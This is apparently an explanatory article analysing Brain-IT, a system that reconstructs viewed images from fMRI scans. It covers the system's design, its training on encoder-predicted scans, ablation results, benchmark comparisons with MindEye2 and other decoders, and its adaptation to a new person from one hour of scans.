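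Deep Image Prior uses an untrained convolutional network $G_\theta$. The network receives random noise $n$ and produces a picture, and an optimiser adjusts its weights $\theta$ until the picture's VGG features resemble the predicted ones:

$$\min_\theta \; \sum_{l=1}^{5} \text{dist}\big(F_l(G_\theta(n)),\, \hat F_l\big)$$

$F_l$ computes the VGG features at layer $l$, $\hat F_l$ contains BIT's predictions of them, and all five layers have equal weight. A convolutional network applies the same small filters everywhere in the picture, so it produces coherent regions and outlines more easily than random speckle. This tendency is the "prior" in the name, and it comes from the network's structure rather than from training images.

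The optimisation takes 2,000 steps and starts from scratch for every scan. It produces a coarse image of 112 by 112 pixels. Unlike the autoencoders that produce the rough images in Brain-Diffuser and MindEye, the network that generates this image was not trained on photographs, though VGG was.

### Combining the two branches

Brain-IT enlarges the coarse picture to 256 by 256 pixels, converts it to a latent and adds noise to match the level at step 14 of the 38-step diffusion process. Starting from that step, the generator removes the noise, guided by the 256 semantic tokens. The refinement step from MindEye2 then makes the picture look more natural.

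About 24 of the 38 steps (63%) remain at that point, compared with 74% in Brain-Diffuser and 80% in the Osaka system. The comparison is rough because the systems spread the noise differently over their steps, but it suggests that Brain-IT gives its generator less opportunity to change the layout. That is sensible only if the coarse picture is usually right, because the generator starts from its layout.

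### Training on predicted scans

Beliy and colleagues also use the Universal Brain Encoder to predict how each of the eight NSD subjects' brains would have responded to about 120,000 COCO photographs that none of them saw. BIT trains on these photographs along with those that have real scans. Each pass through the data includes every extra photograph once, paired with the predicted scan of a randomly chosen subject.

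In *From voxels to pixels and back* (2019), Beliy, Gaziv and colleagues at the Weizmann Institute had already used images without scans to train a reconstruction system.

Predicted scans seem to preserve most of the information a decoder uses. In the encoder paper, Beliy and colleagues took a MindEye model trained on subject 1's real scans and ran it on predicted scans of the test photographs. The reconstructions were about as close to the originals as those from real scans, with a mean squared error of 27.00 compared with 26.97, although SSIM fell from 0.139 to 0.123.

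The extra photographs add the encoder's predictions of how brains would respond to a wider range of scenes. They add no new brain measurements, because the encoder learns from the same scans as BIT.

Training on this larger set took fairly little computing time, 60 processor-hours for the whole system. The low-level branch took 12 hours on one H100, a processor for AI work. The semantic branch took 8 hours on one H100 and then 10 hours on four.

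### Tests of the clusters and the extra images

Beliy and colleagues changed one component at a time and measured the effect on the 40-hour scores. To test anatomical clusters, they grouped voxels by their coordinates on a standard map of the cortex. The last column gives MindEye2's scores for comparison.

| Metric | Full system, 128 functional clusters | Anatomical clusters | 8 functional clusters | 512 functional clusters | Without extra images | MindEye2 |
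|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixCorr | 0.386 | 0.378 | 0.379 | 0.392 | 0.365 | 0.322 |
| SSIM | 0.486 | 0.491 | 0.492 | 0.491 | 0.494 | 0.431 |
| Alex(2) | 98.4% | 98.1% | 97.6% | 98.5% | 97.5% | 96.1% |
| Alex(5) | 99.5% | 99.3% | 99.1% | 99.5% | 99.1% | 98.6% |
| Incep | 97.3% | 96.6% | 96.6% | 97.4% | 96.5% | 95.4% |
| CLIP | 96.4% | 95.6% | 95.6% | 96.1% | 95.2% | 93.0% |
| Eff (lower is better) | 0.564 | 0.589 | 0.588 | 0.569 | 0.592 | 0.619 |
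| SwAV (lower is better) | 0.320 | 0.336 | 0.334 | 0.322 | 0.340 | 0.344 |

Every version of Brain-IT in the table scores better than MindEye2 on all eight metrics, so no single one of these components accounts for the whole lead.

Beliy and colleagues call Brain-IT "brain-inspired" because it groups voxels with similar functions and lets information flow from these groups to particular parts of the picture. Grouping by function contributes little to layout. Replacing the functional groups with anatomical ones lowers PixCorr by only 0.008, an eighth of Brain-IT's lead over MindEye2 on that metric. The change affects content more, lowering CLIP by 0.8 points, about a quarter of the lead on CLIP, and worsening SwAV by 0.016, two thirds of the lead on SwAV.

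There are two likely reasons why the effect isn't larger. Neighbouring voxels often respond to similar things, so anatomical clusters are also partly functional. In both versions, BIT also learns an embedding for each voxel and can use differences between voxels in the same cluster. The preprint doesn't include a version with randomly assigned voxels, which would show whether meaningful clusters are necessary.

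The number of clusters has a similarly small effect. Between 8 and 512 clusters, PixCorr rises with each doubling, from 0.379 to 0.392. The researchers give no margins of error, but such a steady rise is unlikely to be pure chance. CLIP is highest with 128 clusters.

The version with 8 clusters is also relevant to the criticism that older systems compress a scan into one global summary. With 128 clusters, the tokens contain 65,536 numbers, more than there are voxels. With 8 clusters, they contain only 4,096, and each token summarises about 5,000 voxels on average. MindEye and MindEye2 also compress a scan to 4,096 numbers. Since Brain-IT still scores higher than MindEye2 with 8 clusters, the size of the summary can't be the main reason for the difference in their scores.

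The way Brain-IT forms and uses its tokens may matter more, but the tests don't isolate its effect. For example, none of them replaces the attention layers with a fully connected network. Comparing Brain-IT with MindEye2 doesn't isolate it either, because Brain-IT also uses more than twice as many voxels, a new low-level branch and a generator trained on BIT's predictions. NeuroPictor provides some evidence for keeping a scan's information in several vectors, since it lost much of its accuracy in layout when its encoder passed on only one.

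The attention maps mentioned in the online summary of the conference paper show that, for each side of a picture, BIT relies mainly on clusters in the opposite half of the brain. The visual cortex processes each side in that opposite half, so BIT has learned something about how the visual cortex is organised. But Brain-Diffuser's linear regressions also learned which voxels correspond to which parts of a picture, so this knowledge doesn't by itself explain better reconstructions.

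### Why predicted scans help

Removing the extra images has a larger effect than changing the clusters. PixCorr falls by 0.021, a third of Brain-IT's lead over MindEye2, and CLIP falls by 1.2 points. Only SSIM improves, and it is also slightly higher in the other altered versions.

In *Concept Generalization in Visual Brain Decoding via Encoder-Generated fMRI*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) investigated where this benefit comes from. They retrained Brain-IT, MindEye2 and Brain-Diffuser without extra images, then removed one broad group of objects at a time, such as animals, from a subject's training photographs. They tested the systems on photographs containing the missing group and used an object detector to check whether the reconstructions showed the right objects.

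Brain-IT reproduced the right kind of object 49.5% of the time when the group's photographs were in the subject's training data and 31.2% when they weren't. Adding predicted scans for the missing photographs raised the lower figure to 38.6%, recovering about 40% of the drop. The predicted scans came from the Universal Brain Encoder, which wasn't trained on the subject's real responses to those photographs either.

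The experiment also provides an independent check on Brain-IT's design, because another team trained both Brain-IT and MindEye2. With the group included in training, but without the extra images and their predicted scans, Brain-IT still scored higher than MindEye2 on these photographs. Its PixCorr was 0.337, compared with 0.255 for MindEye2, and its CLIP score was 95.0%, compared with 93.0%.

A larger training set alone doesn't explain the improvement. In a test on subject 1 with a version of MindEye2, Kim and colleagues added the same number of predicted scans in three ways and measured how much of the lost object recall returned:

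| Added training pairs | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|
| Other photographs with their predicted scans | 2% |
| Photographs of the missing group with predicted scans of other photographs | 12% |
| Photographs of the missing group with their own predicted scans | 64% |

Much of what the extra images add to Brain-IT is probably information about pictures from DINOv2, the image network inside the encoder. The encoder translates this information into the form of a scan. DINOv2 was trained on a huge collection of images and can represent an animal even if the encoder was not trained on a brain's response to one. When Kim and colleagues replaced the encoder with a simple linear regression from fixed DINOv2 features, the predicted scans still helped. With an untrained image network, they gave almost no benefit.

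Predicted scans also help when no group is missing. Kim and colleagues trained the systems on between 225 and 9,000 of a subject's photographs and added three predicted scans for each. For Brain-IT, this typically helped as much as having 1.9 times as many photographs with real scans. However, real scans of a missing group worked better than predicted ones, and predicted scans helped with a group only if the added photographs included it. Brain-IT's extra images come from COCO, as do the test photographs, so they prepare it for the kinds of scene in the NSD test set.

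## Brain-IT's measured gains in layout and content

Michal Irani, who leads the Weizmann group, said that earlier models preserve the meaning of a picture reasonably well but make mistakes in "basic features such as composition and colour" (Jeffay, 2026, *AI system that can ‘read your mind’ developed in Israel*). According to Irani, Brain-IT does better on both the content and the details. Composition and colour are part of layout, so if Irani is right, Brain-IT should lead most clearly on the low-level metrics.

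### Scores with 40 hours of scans

The table gives the scores that Beliy and colleagues list for systems trained on the full data, averaged over subjects 1, 2, 5 and 7. The Osaka row is for the improved version with decoded captions.

| Metric | Better | Osaka system | MindEye2 | Best earlier score | Brain-IT | Lead over the best earlier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixCorr | Higher | 0.246 | 0.322 | 0.322 (MindEye2 and MindTuner) | 0.386 | 0.064 |
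| SSIM | Higher | 0.410 | 0.431 | 0.431 (MindEye2) | 0.486 | 0.055 |
| Alex(2) | Higher | 78.9% | 96.1% | 96.5% (NeuroPictor) | 98.4% | 1.9 points |
| Alex(5) | Higher | 85.6% | 98.6% | 98.8% (MindTuner) | 99.5% | 0.7 points |
| Incep | Higher | 83.8% | 95.4% | 96.8% (NeuroVLA) | 97.3% | 0.5 points |
| CLIP | Higher | 82.1% | 93.0% | 97.5% (NeuroVLA) | 96.4% | −1.1 points |
| Eff | Lower | 0.811 | 0.619 | 0.612 (MindTuner) | 0.564 | 0.048 |
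| SwAV | Lower | 0.504 | 0.344 | 0.321 (NeuroVLA) | 0.320 | 0.001 |

The best earlier scores come from four different systems, none of which comes close to Brain-IT on all eight metrics. MindEye2, for example, scores worse than Brain-IT on every metric.

The percentages are so close to 100 that sizeable differences between the systems look small. Each of the 1,000 test photographs has one right reconstruction and 999 wrong ones. On Alex(2), the average number of wrong reconstructions that match the photograph better than the right one is 211 for the Osaka system, 39 for MindEye2 and 16 for Brain-IT. On CLIP, the averages are 179, 70 and 36. Brain-IT therefore makes about half as many errors as MindEye2 on CLIP, and fewer than half as many on Alex(2).

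Brain-IT leads on seven of the eight standard metrics in the preprint's results table, while NeuroVLA has the best CLIP score. The table's caption gives this count correctly, but in the introduction Beliy and colleagues claim a lead on all the metrics. Brain-IT's lead on SwAV is only 0.001, and the preprint gives no error bars to show whether a difference that small is meaningful.

A study that used EEG, which records electrical activity at the scalp, instead of fMRI gives a rough idea of the random variation. *Brain-to-Image Retrieval and Reconstruction via Multimodal EEG Alignment* (2026) reconstructed 200 images from one person's EEG and repeated the process with ten random seeds. The standard deviation across seeds was 0.013 for PixCorr, 0.005 for SSIM, 0.004 for Eff, 0.005 for SwAV and about one percentage point for the two-way metrics.

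Brain-IT's scores should vary less than those in the EEG study because they average over 4,000 reconstructions (1,000 per subject) rather than 200. If all the variation came from chance in individual pictures, it would shrink by a factor of $\sqrt{4000/200} \approx 4.5$, to about 0.001 for SwAV. Variation from training would shrink less. Brain-IT and NeuroVLA are therefore tied on SwAV, and the half-point lead on Incep is uncertain. The leads in PixCorr, SSIM and Eff are 5 to 12 times as large as the variation in the EEG study, even without the reduction.

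### What the low-level scores show about layout

Brain-IT leads on all four low-level metrics, but each of them measures layout imperfectly.

PixCorr gives the most direct evidence. Brain-IT's score of 0.386 is 20% higher than the best earlier one. The correlation is still modest, since a reconstruction accounts for only about 15% of the variation in the original's pixel values, compared with about 10% for MindEye2. PixCorr can't distinguish a misplaced object from one in the wrong colour.

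Correct content alone is unlikely to produce such a score. *SPSC* (2026), a paper on reconstruction from EEG, reports a check in which an image generator received the true CLIP embeddings of the test images and no brain data. The generated images scored 99.5% on CLIP but only 0.199 on PixCorr and 85.8% on Alex(2), because the generator preserved the objects' identity but changed texture and arrangement. The test images and generator differ from Brain-IT's, so the numbers aren't directly comparable.

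A misplaced outline lowers SSIM, but a reconstruction with a poor layout can still score fairly high, as happened with the Osaka system. In *AVID*, a test of MindEye on scans of people imagining scenes gave an average SSIM of 0.291 with the right scans and 0.283 with shuffled ones. A lead on SSIM alone would therefore be weak evidence of a better layout.

Small shifts in position have little effect on Alex(2), as NeuroPictor's scores suggested. Alex(5) uses a coarser grid and responds more to parts of objects, so it reflects layout even less.

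The results are more convincing together than separately. Blur tends to raise PixCorr and SSIM, while Alex(2) scores are higher when edges and textures match the original. Brain-IT makes fewer than half as many errors on Alex(2) as NeuroPictor, the best earlier system on that metric. Its Alex(2) score would probably have fallen if its images had only become blurrier than those of earlier systems. The most likely explanation is that Brain-IT puts more shapes and edges in the right places.

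### Colour and perceptual similarity

Standard SSIM uses greyscale images, so it can't test Irani's point about colour. Beliy and colleagues therefore also computed SSIM on colour images for subject 1, along with the LPIPS metric. The table includes the greyscale scores for comparison.

| System | Greyscale SSIM, four subjects | Colour SSIM, subject 1 | LPIPS, subject 1 (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
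| NeuroPictor | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.628 |
| MindEye2 | 0.431 | 0.383 | 0.624 |
| MindTuner | 0.421 | 0.371 | 0.638 |
| Brain-IT | 0.486 | 0.472 | 0.596 |

Colour SSIM usually applies the same formula to the red, green and blue values separately and averages the results. Suppose a flat red area has a red value of 0.8 in the original and 0.2 in the reconstruction, because the generator painted it green. The part of the formula that compares brightness then gives, for the red values,

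$$\frac{2 \times 0.8 \times 0.2 + 0.0001}{0.8^2 + 0.2^2 + 0.0001} \approx 0.47$$

The greyscale version would give a score near 1 if the red and the green were equally bright.

Brain-IT leads MindEye2 by 0.089 on colour SSIM and by 0.055 on greyscale SSIM, which fits Irani's claim that the older systems often get colours wrong. But the colour scores come from subject 1 alone, while the greyscale scores are averages over four subjects, so part of the difference could be specific to subject 1. Colour SSIM also depends on brightness and shape, since an outline usually appears in the red, green and blue values alike, so a measure of colour alone would be better evidence.

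LPIPS stands for learned perceptual image patch similarity. It compares the features that a neural network, here AlexNet, computes at each position in the two images:

$$\text{LPIPS}(I, R) = \sum_l \frac{1}{H_l W_l} \sum_{h,w} \big\lVert w_l \odot \big(f^{\,l}_{hw}(I) - f^{\,l}_{hw}(R)\big) \big\rVert^2$$

Here $f^{\,l}_{hw}$ is the list of features at layer $l$ and position $(h, w)$, scaled to length 1, and $H_l$ and $W_l$ are the height and width of the grid. The weights $w_l$ were chosen to match people's judgments of which of two altered images looks more like an original. Two identical images score 0.

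Brain-IT's LPIPS is 0.028 lower than MindEye2's, a 4.5% improvement. The lead is clear, since the three older systems differ from each other by at most 0.014, but it is much smaller in relative terms than Brain-IT's lead on PixCorr. LPIPS is the only metric in the preprint designed to agree with human judgments, and by that measure Brain-IT's reconstructions are noticeably better than earlier ones but still far from the originals.

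Beliy and colleagues computed these additional scores themselves from reconstructions that the other teams had published or shared. This comparison is therefore better controlled than the main table, where the other systems' scores come from earlier publications, but it covers only one subject, whose scans are the cleanest, and leaves out NeuroVLA.

### What each branch contributes

Beliy and colleagues also scored the two branches separately. They scored the low-level branch on its coarse picture, without any diffusion, and the semantic branch on images the generator made without starting from that picture.

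| Metric | Low-level branch alone | Semantic branch alone | Both branches | MindEye2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixCorr | 0.438 | 0.336 | 0.386 | 0.322 |
| SSIM | 0.505 | 0.431 | 0.486 | 0.431 |
| Alex(2) | 97.4% | 98.5% | 98.4% | 96.1% |
| Alex(5) | 99.1% | 99.4% | 99.5% | 98.6% |
| Incep | 95.9% | 96.1% | 97.3% | 95.4% |
| CLIP | 85.8% | 95.2% | 96.4% | 93.0% |
| Eff (lower is better) | 0.688 | 0.602 | 0.564 | 0.619 |
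| SwAV (lower is better) | 0.480 | 0.345 | 0.320 | 0.344 |

The coarse picture accounts for most of Brain-IT's lead over MindEye2 in PixCorr and all of it in SSIM. The semantic branch alone scores only 0.014 higher than MindEye2 in PixCorr, and the coarse picture adds another 0.050. On Alex(2), the semantic branch does just as well without the coarse picture, so Brain-IT's semantic tokens contain a good deal of information about edges and their positions.

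MindEye2 predicts the same kind of tokens as Brain-IT and uses essentially the same generator, but its PixCorr of 0.322 is helped by averaging a blurry picture into the result. Before that step and the rest of its refinement, it scored 0.278. Brain-IT's semantic branch reaches 0.336 without any coarse picture. Either BIT predicts the tokens more accurately, or joint training has improved how the generator uses them. The branch test can't distinguish between the two explanations.

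Brain-IT's coarse picture also conveys some of the image's content. It scores better than the complete Osaka system on all eight metrics, although it is made without an image generator trained on photographs. In the examples that Beliy and colleagues show, it captures the colours of a computer screen and desk and the outlines of two giraffes. MindEye2's blurry picture, by comparison, scores only 57.2% on CLIP. The VGG features that Brain-IT predicts include those from late layers, which respond to kinds of object, whereas MindEye2 predicts an autoencoder's latent, which mainly describes appearance.

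The coarse picture's high Incep score may come partly from the similarity between VGG-16 and Inception-V3, which both learned to classify photographs. Brain-IT adjusts the coarse picture until its VGG features match the predicted ones, so the picture could contain patterns that Inception-V3 recognises more readily than a person would. Its CLIP score is about 10 points lower than its Incep score, which fits this explanation because CLIP learned from captions instead.

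In Brain-Diffuser and MindEye, adding a coarse image hardly changed the CLIP score. In Brain-IT, adding the coarse image from the low-level branch to the semantic branch raises CLIP by 1.2 points and improves Incep, Eff and SwAV. Beliy and colleagues observe that the low-level branch often corrects the content of a reconstruction. For instance, an outline with a long neck could make the generator less likely to turn a giraffe into a horse.

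### Why the coarse picture has the best pixel score

The finished picture has a lower PixCorr than the coarse picture it started from (0.386 compared with 0.438). This is because a realistic picture has to show one possibility where the scan leaves several open, while a blurry one can show a mixture of them.

Suppose a photograph shows a white square on black, covering a tenth of the picture, and the scan narrows the square's position down to two equally likely places that don't overlap. A generator that produces a sharp picture has to choose one. If it chooses correctly, PixCorr is 1, and if not, it is −0.11. The average is

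$$\frac{1 + (-0.11)}{2} \approx 0.44$$

A picture with a half-bright square in both places never looks like the original. Yet its covariance with the original is 0.04, and the standard deviations are 0.3 for the original and 0.2 for the mixture, so its PixCorr is always

$$\frac{0.04}{0.3 \times 0.2} \approx 0.67$$

The mixture scores higher because a wrong extreme value lowers PixCorr more than an intermediate value does. A coarse picture similarly has intermediate values wherever the position of an outline is uncertain. The diffusion model then replaces these soft transitions with sharp edges, some of them in the wrong place.

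A higher PixCorr is therefore not always an improvement. Beliy and colleagues could have raised it by letting the diffusion model change less of the coarse picture, but the result would have looked less like a photograph and probably scored worse on content. The comparison with other finished pictures is fairer but still imperfect, because MindEye2's score benefits from the averaging step. In their appendix, they describe Brain-IT's refinement only as a pass through SDXL. If they left out the averaging, the PixCorr comparison slightly understates Brain-IT's advantage in layout.

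### A less uniform lead in content

Brain-IT improves on MindEye2 as clearly in content as in layout. Its content scores are mixed compared with NeuroVLA's. Its Eff score is much better (0.564 against 0.633) and its Incep score is slightly better, but its CLIP score is worse, and the two systems are tied on SwAV.

Brain-IT's lead in content also depends more on its extra training images. Without them, it would lead on five metrics instead of seven: all four low-level metrics and Eff. It would fall behind NeuroVLA on Incep (96.5% against 96.8%) and SwAV (0.340 against 0.321), and further behind on CLIP. The extra images are a legitimate part of the system, but its lead in layout seems to rest more on its design.

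A system can score high on CLIP and still reproduce an image's layout poorly, so NeuroVLA's higher CLIP score doesn't mean its pictures resemble the originals more closely. *FPED* (2026) describes an extreme example, a system that scores 96.7% on CLIP, slightly more than Brain-IT. Its PixCorr is only 0.240, and its Alex(5) score is 85.0%, about the same as the Osaka system's.

*Beyond Hierarchical Alignment* (2026) gives a mathematical example in which matching improves while reconstruction gets worse. Each image consists of a category and one detail, and the brain signal always shows the category but sometimes gets the detail wrong. The task is to match brain signals to images in pairs from different categories. If the detail is right 80% of the time, using the full signal gives 90% accuracy, because a wrong detail can point to the wrong image. Ignoring the detail raises accuracy to 100%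 but makes the detail impossible to reconstruct. The CLIP metric similarly gives little weight to layout.

Content scores can rise even when the input contains no real brain data. In *CHASMBrain*, Vo, Bui and colleagues (2026) predicted scans from images and fed the predicted scans to MindEye2. The reconstructions had higher CLIP and DINOv2 similarity to the original images than reconstructions from real scans did. Vo and colleagues attribute this to the removal of trial-to-trial noise, but caution that the metric may also interact with the generator's tendencies. A gain of a point or two on a content metric could therefore reflect cleaner input to the generator rather than more information from the brain.

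### How fair the comparison is

Beliy and colleagues trained and tested Brain-IT themselves but took the other systems' scores in the main table from earlier publications. Published scores for the same system can differ considerably. For example, *FPED* lists an Incep score of 87.2% and an Eff score of 0.775 for Brain-Diffuser, while Brain-IT's table lists 91.3% and 0.728. The 4.1-point difference on Incep is larger than any of Brain-IT's leads over the best earlier two-way scores. The comparison with MindEye2 is less vulnerable to this problem because both teams used all 40 sessions and the same 1,000 test photographs.

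Beliy and colleagues state that NeuroPictor, NeuroVLA and the less accurate DREAM, UMBRAE and MindBridge were tested on 982 photographs instead of the full 1,000. The missing 18 could change a comparison only where two systems' scores are nearly tied. A perfect PixCorr of 1 on all 18 would raise NeuroPictor's average only from 0.229 to 0.243. On SwAV, however, NeuroVLA would tie with Brain-IT if it averaged 0.265 on those 18 photographs instead of its average of 0.321 on the other 982.

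Newer papers still differ in how many test photographs they use. *Versatile Framework with Semantic and Structural guidance for Image Reconstruction*, from June 2026, uses 982, whereas *Beyond Hierarchical Alignment* uses 1,000, as do Vo and colleagues. Systems trained on 37 sessions had about 7% fewer training trials than those trained on 40. Beliy and colleagues call this difference relatively minor, and it doesn't affect the comparison with MindEye2 or MindTuner.

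The choice of voxels could matter more. Brain-IT uses more than twice as many as MindEye2, and the additional ones may contain useful information that MindEye2 lacked. The preprint doesn't include a version of Brain-IT limited to MindEye2's smaller region, so it is unclear how much of the lead comes from the extra voxels.

The systems also use different image generators. *NeurIPS* (2026), a paper on decoding from the surface of the cortex that shares its name with a conference, controlled for this by generating every system's reconstructions with the same version of Versatile Diffusion, 50 steps and the same guidance settings. Any differences in the scores then had to come from how each system decoded the scans. Brain-IT's table compares complete systems, so it shows which one produces better images but not why.

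The results come from only four subjects, which limits how far they apply to other people. Each subject's average is fairly precise because it covers a thousand photographs. But if two systems were equally good in general, one or the other would still win on all four subjects with a probability of one in eight. The large leads in PixCorr and SSIM are unlikely to be due to the choice of subjects, but the small leads could be.

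Beliy and colleagues report no human ratings in the preprint either. This gap matters because judges in the MindEye2 study clearly preferred refined pictures to unrefined ones, even though the refined pictures had lower Incep and CLIP scores. A similar test with reconstructions from Brain-IT, MindEye2 and NeuroVLA would show whether people notice the gains in layout.

### Comparisons by other teams

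The best independent evidence is still the retraining by Kim and colleagues. Even without extra images, Brain-IT led MindEye2 in PixCorr by slightly more than in the original comparison, although the selection of photographs was different. The lead is therefore unlikely to come from copied scores or the extra images.

Beliy and colleagues have published their code, so other teams can repeat the training. In June 2026, the code page listed pretrained weights and the full scripts for preparing the NSD data as planned additions. Anyone checking the published scores would therefore have had to train the system first, and the last stage requires two H200 GPUs or four H100s.

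Newer papers don't always use Brain-IT as a baseline. *FPED* compares its system with Brain-Diffuser, MindBridge and MindEye2. *Many Brains, One Geometry* (Khajehnejad, Tronti and colleagues, 2026) discusses Brain-IT but compares its own model with ridge regression and a simplified version of MindEye. That model finds matching photographs instead of generating pictures, so its results can't be compared with Brain-IT's. In *NEURONS++*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a system that reconstructs both images and videos. They claim the best video results so far but call their image reconstructions only "competitive".

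## Adapting to a new person with one hour of scans

A reconstruction system has to learn what a new person's voxels respond to, and scanner time is expensive. Irani told Jeffay that "every other model requires dozens of hours of brain scans" to do this, while Brain-IT needs only one. Before it uses that hour of scans from the new person, Brain-IT has already trained on far more data from other people.

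### What Brain-IT learns about a new person

Adaptation takes two steps:

1. Beliy and colleagues first adapt the Universal Brain Encoder, which predicts scans from images, to the new person's scans. This gives each of the person's voxels an encoder embedding. The embedding assigns the voxel to one of the 128 clusters and supplies the starting value for the voxel's embedding in BIT.
2. They then train BIT's voxel embeddings on the person's real scans, along with scans that the adapted encoder predicts for photographs the person never saw.

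Everything else stays frozen, including the cluster embeddings, the transformer layers and the image generator. If $\theta$ stands for these frozen weights and $D$ for the new person's voxel embeddings, the second step solves

$$\hat D = \arg\min_{D} \sum_i L\big(B_\theta(x_i, D),\; y_i\big)$$

Here $x_i$ is a real or predicted scan, $y_i$ is the matching photograph or its features, and $B_\theta$ is the part of the system being trained. The semantic branch goes through the same two stages as in the original training.

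The frozen part was trained on a lot of data. MindEye2's one-hour version builds on a model trained on the other seven NSD subjects. If Brain-IT's one-hour version does the same, and the new person is one of the four who completed all their planned scans, the other seven provide 244 sessions of about an hour each.

The voxel embeddings contain about 20 million numbers in each of the two BITs, while one NSD session has only 750 trials. The embeddings should still avoid merely fitting noise, because they start from sensible values, the frozen network limits what they can express, and the predicted scans enlarge the training set. Beliy and colleagues consider the predicted scans particularly important for new people, but the preprint doesn't include a one-hour version without them. It is therefore unclear how much each of these features contributes.

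### Scores after one hour

The table compares the one-hour scores that Beliy and colleagues list with two sets of 40-hour scores. Every score is an average over subjects 1, 2, 5 and 7. In the one-hour setting, each subject in turn is treated as the new person.

| Metric | MindEye2, 1 hour | MindTuner, 1 hour | Brain-IT, 1 hour | MindEye2, 40 hours | Brain-IT, 40 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixCorr | 0.195 | 0.224 | 0.331 | 0.322 | 0.386 |
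| SSIM | 0.419 | 0.420 | 0.473 | 0.431 | 0.486 |
| Alex(2) | 84.2% | 87.8% | 97.1% | 96.1% | 98.4% |
| Alex(5) | 90.6% | 93.6% | 98.6% | 98.6% | 99.5% |
| Incep | 81.2% | 84.8% | 94.4% | 95.4% | 97.3% |
| CLIP | 79.2% | 83.5% | 93.0% | 93.0% | 96.4% |
| Eff (lower is better) | 0.810 | 0.780 | 0.648 | 0.619 | 0.564 |
| SwAV (lower is better) | 0.468 | 0.440 | 0.370 | 0.344 | 0.320 |

With one hour of data, Brain-IT leads on every metric, and by much more than with 40 hours. On CLIP, it gets 7.0% of the comparisons wrong, compared with 16.5% for MindTuner and 20.8% for MindEye2. When the data shrink from 40 hours to one, PixCorr falls by 14% for Brain-IT and 39% for MindEye2.

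Beliy and colleagues call Brain-IT's one-hour results comparable to those of earlier methods trained on 40 hours. This is fair when the comparison is with MindEye2 trained on 40 hours. Brain-IT is better on three of the four layout metrics, although its lead in PixCorr is only 0.009, and the two systems tie on the fourth, Alex(5). On the content metrics, they tie on CLIP, and Brain-IT is slightly worse on Incep, Eff and SwAV. Brain-IT's four content scores are close to those of the original MindEye trained on 40 hours, which has the same Eff score of 0.648 and a CLIP score of 93.3%.

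The claim doesn't hold for every earlier system. NeuroVLA, trained on its full data, has error rates of 2.5% on CLIP and 3.2% on Incep, at most about half those of Brain-IT with one hour of scans. Brain-IT also improves with more scanning, and its error rate on CLIP is about half as high with 40 hours as with one.

### Earlier systems that need only an hour

Irani's statement about other models is wrong if taken literally. Scotti and colleagues put "1 Hour of Data" in the title of their 2024 paper on MindEye2, and Gong and colleagues also presented one-hour results for MindTuner before Brain-IT appeared. Both systems can adapt to a new person with one hour of scans, but their reconstructions are much less accurate than Brain-IT's.

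Scotti and colleagues made a similar claim in 2024, that one hour of scans with MindEye2 gives about the same quality as 40 hours with a model trained on a single person. The scores support this only for the weaker single-person models. The one-hour MindEye2 is roughly level with the Osaka system trained on 40 hours, scoring better on AlexNet's two layers, worse on PixCorr, Incep and CLIP, and almost the same on Eff. It is far behind the original MindEye, which has a PixCorr of 0.319. Brain-IT's claim is stronger because, with one hour of scans, Brain-IT matches much better systems.

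MindEye2 also loses accuracy in the retrieval test with 300 candidates. It finds the right photograph 98.3% of the time with 40 hours of data and 57.4% with one hour.

### Results with 15 and 30 minutes

Beliy and colleagues also adapted Brain-IT with less than an hour of scans, but only for subject 1.

| Metric, subject 1 | 15 minutes | 30 minutes | 1 hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| PixCorr | 0.336 | 0.378 | 0.396 |
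| SSIM | 0.476 | 0.480 | 0.484 |
| Alex(2) | 97.6% | 99.1% | 99.4% |
| Alex(5) | 98.4% | 99.3% | 99.6% |
| Incep | 90.7% | 94.3% | 95.9% |
| CLIP | 91.3% | 93.3% | 94.7% |
| Eff (lower is better) | 0.706 | 0.652 | 0.619 |
| SwAV (lower is better) | 0.404 | 0.372 | 0.348 |

These scores aren't comparable with the four-subject averages because subject 1 has the cleanest scans. With one hour of data, subject 1's PixCorr is 0.396 and the four-subject average is 0.331, so the other three subjects must average about 0.309. Comparing subject 1's 15-minute PixCorr of 0.336 with that four-subject average would make 15 minutes of scans falsely appear to work as well as an hour.

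For subject 1 alone, MindEye2 has a PixCorr of 0.374 and a CLIP score of 93.6% with 40 hours of scans. Brain-IT reaches about the same level with 30 minutes. With 15 minutes it falls short of that level but is still well ahead of MindTuner with a full hour, which has a PixCorr of 0.264. Brain-IT's low-level scores are already high after 15 minutes. Its content scores improve more with further scanning, with errors on Incep falling from 9.3% to 4.1% between 15 minutes and an hour.

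The preprint equates 15 minutes with 450 fMRI samples, which doesn't fit the timing of NSD. A trial lasts four seconds, so 15 minutes of viewing contain

$$\frac{15 \times 60}{4} = 225$$

trials, and a quarter of a 750-trial session contains about 188. It takes 30 minutes to show 450 photographs. The figure may belong to the 30-minute setting, or the "15-minute" version may have used twice as much data as its name suggests.

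The discrepancy also matters for the main, one-hour result. At 450 samples per 15 minutes, an hour would be 1,800 trials, or 2.4 NSD sessions. Scotti and colleagues state that their one-hour MindEye2 model used the subject's first session of 750 trials. Beliy and colleagues give no trial count for their one-hour setting, so the comparison is fair only if they also used a single session. The 15-minute result is best read as reflecting 15 to 30 minutes of viewing.

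### Adding scans predicted by TRIBE v2

Brain-IT's encoder must learn from the new person's scans before it can predict more of them. Benchetrit, Careil and colleagues (2026), in *Boosting Brain-to-Image Decoding with TRIBE v2 Data Augmentation*, tried an encoder that needs no such adaptation. Meta's TRIBE v2 predicts an average person's fMRI response to video, sound and language. It was trained on more than 1,000 hours of scans from 720 people, with no data from NSD. The researchers turned photographs into three-second still videos, used TRIBE v2 to predict the responses, and added the predictions to a subject's real scans.

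Benchetrit and colleagues mainly tested retrieval, counting how often the right photograph was among the ten closest matches in the test set. For NSD, they treated 900 photographs, each shown once, as about an hour of scanning. With that hour of data, adding eight predicted scans for every real one raised a linear decoder's score by 53%. The decoder's score was still only 43% of what it reached with all 9,000 training photographs, or about ten hours of scanning, compared with about 28% without the predicted scans.

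The predicted scans helped more on BOLD5000, a dataset of four people scanned at 3 tesla. Combining 1.3 hours of real scans with predicted ones gave about 88% of the full-data score. But the task was easier because the test set had only 112 photographs. Guessing would put the right one in the top ten about 9% of the time.

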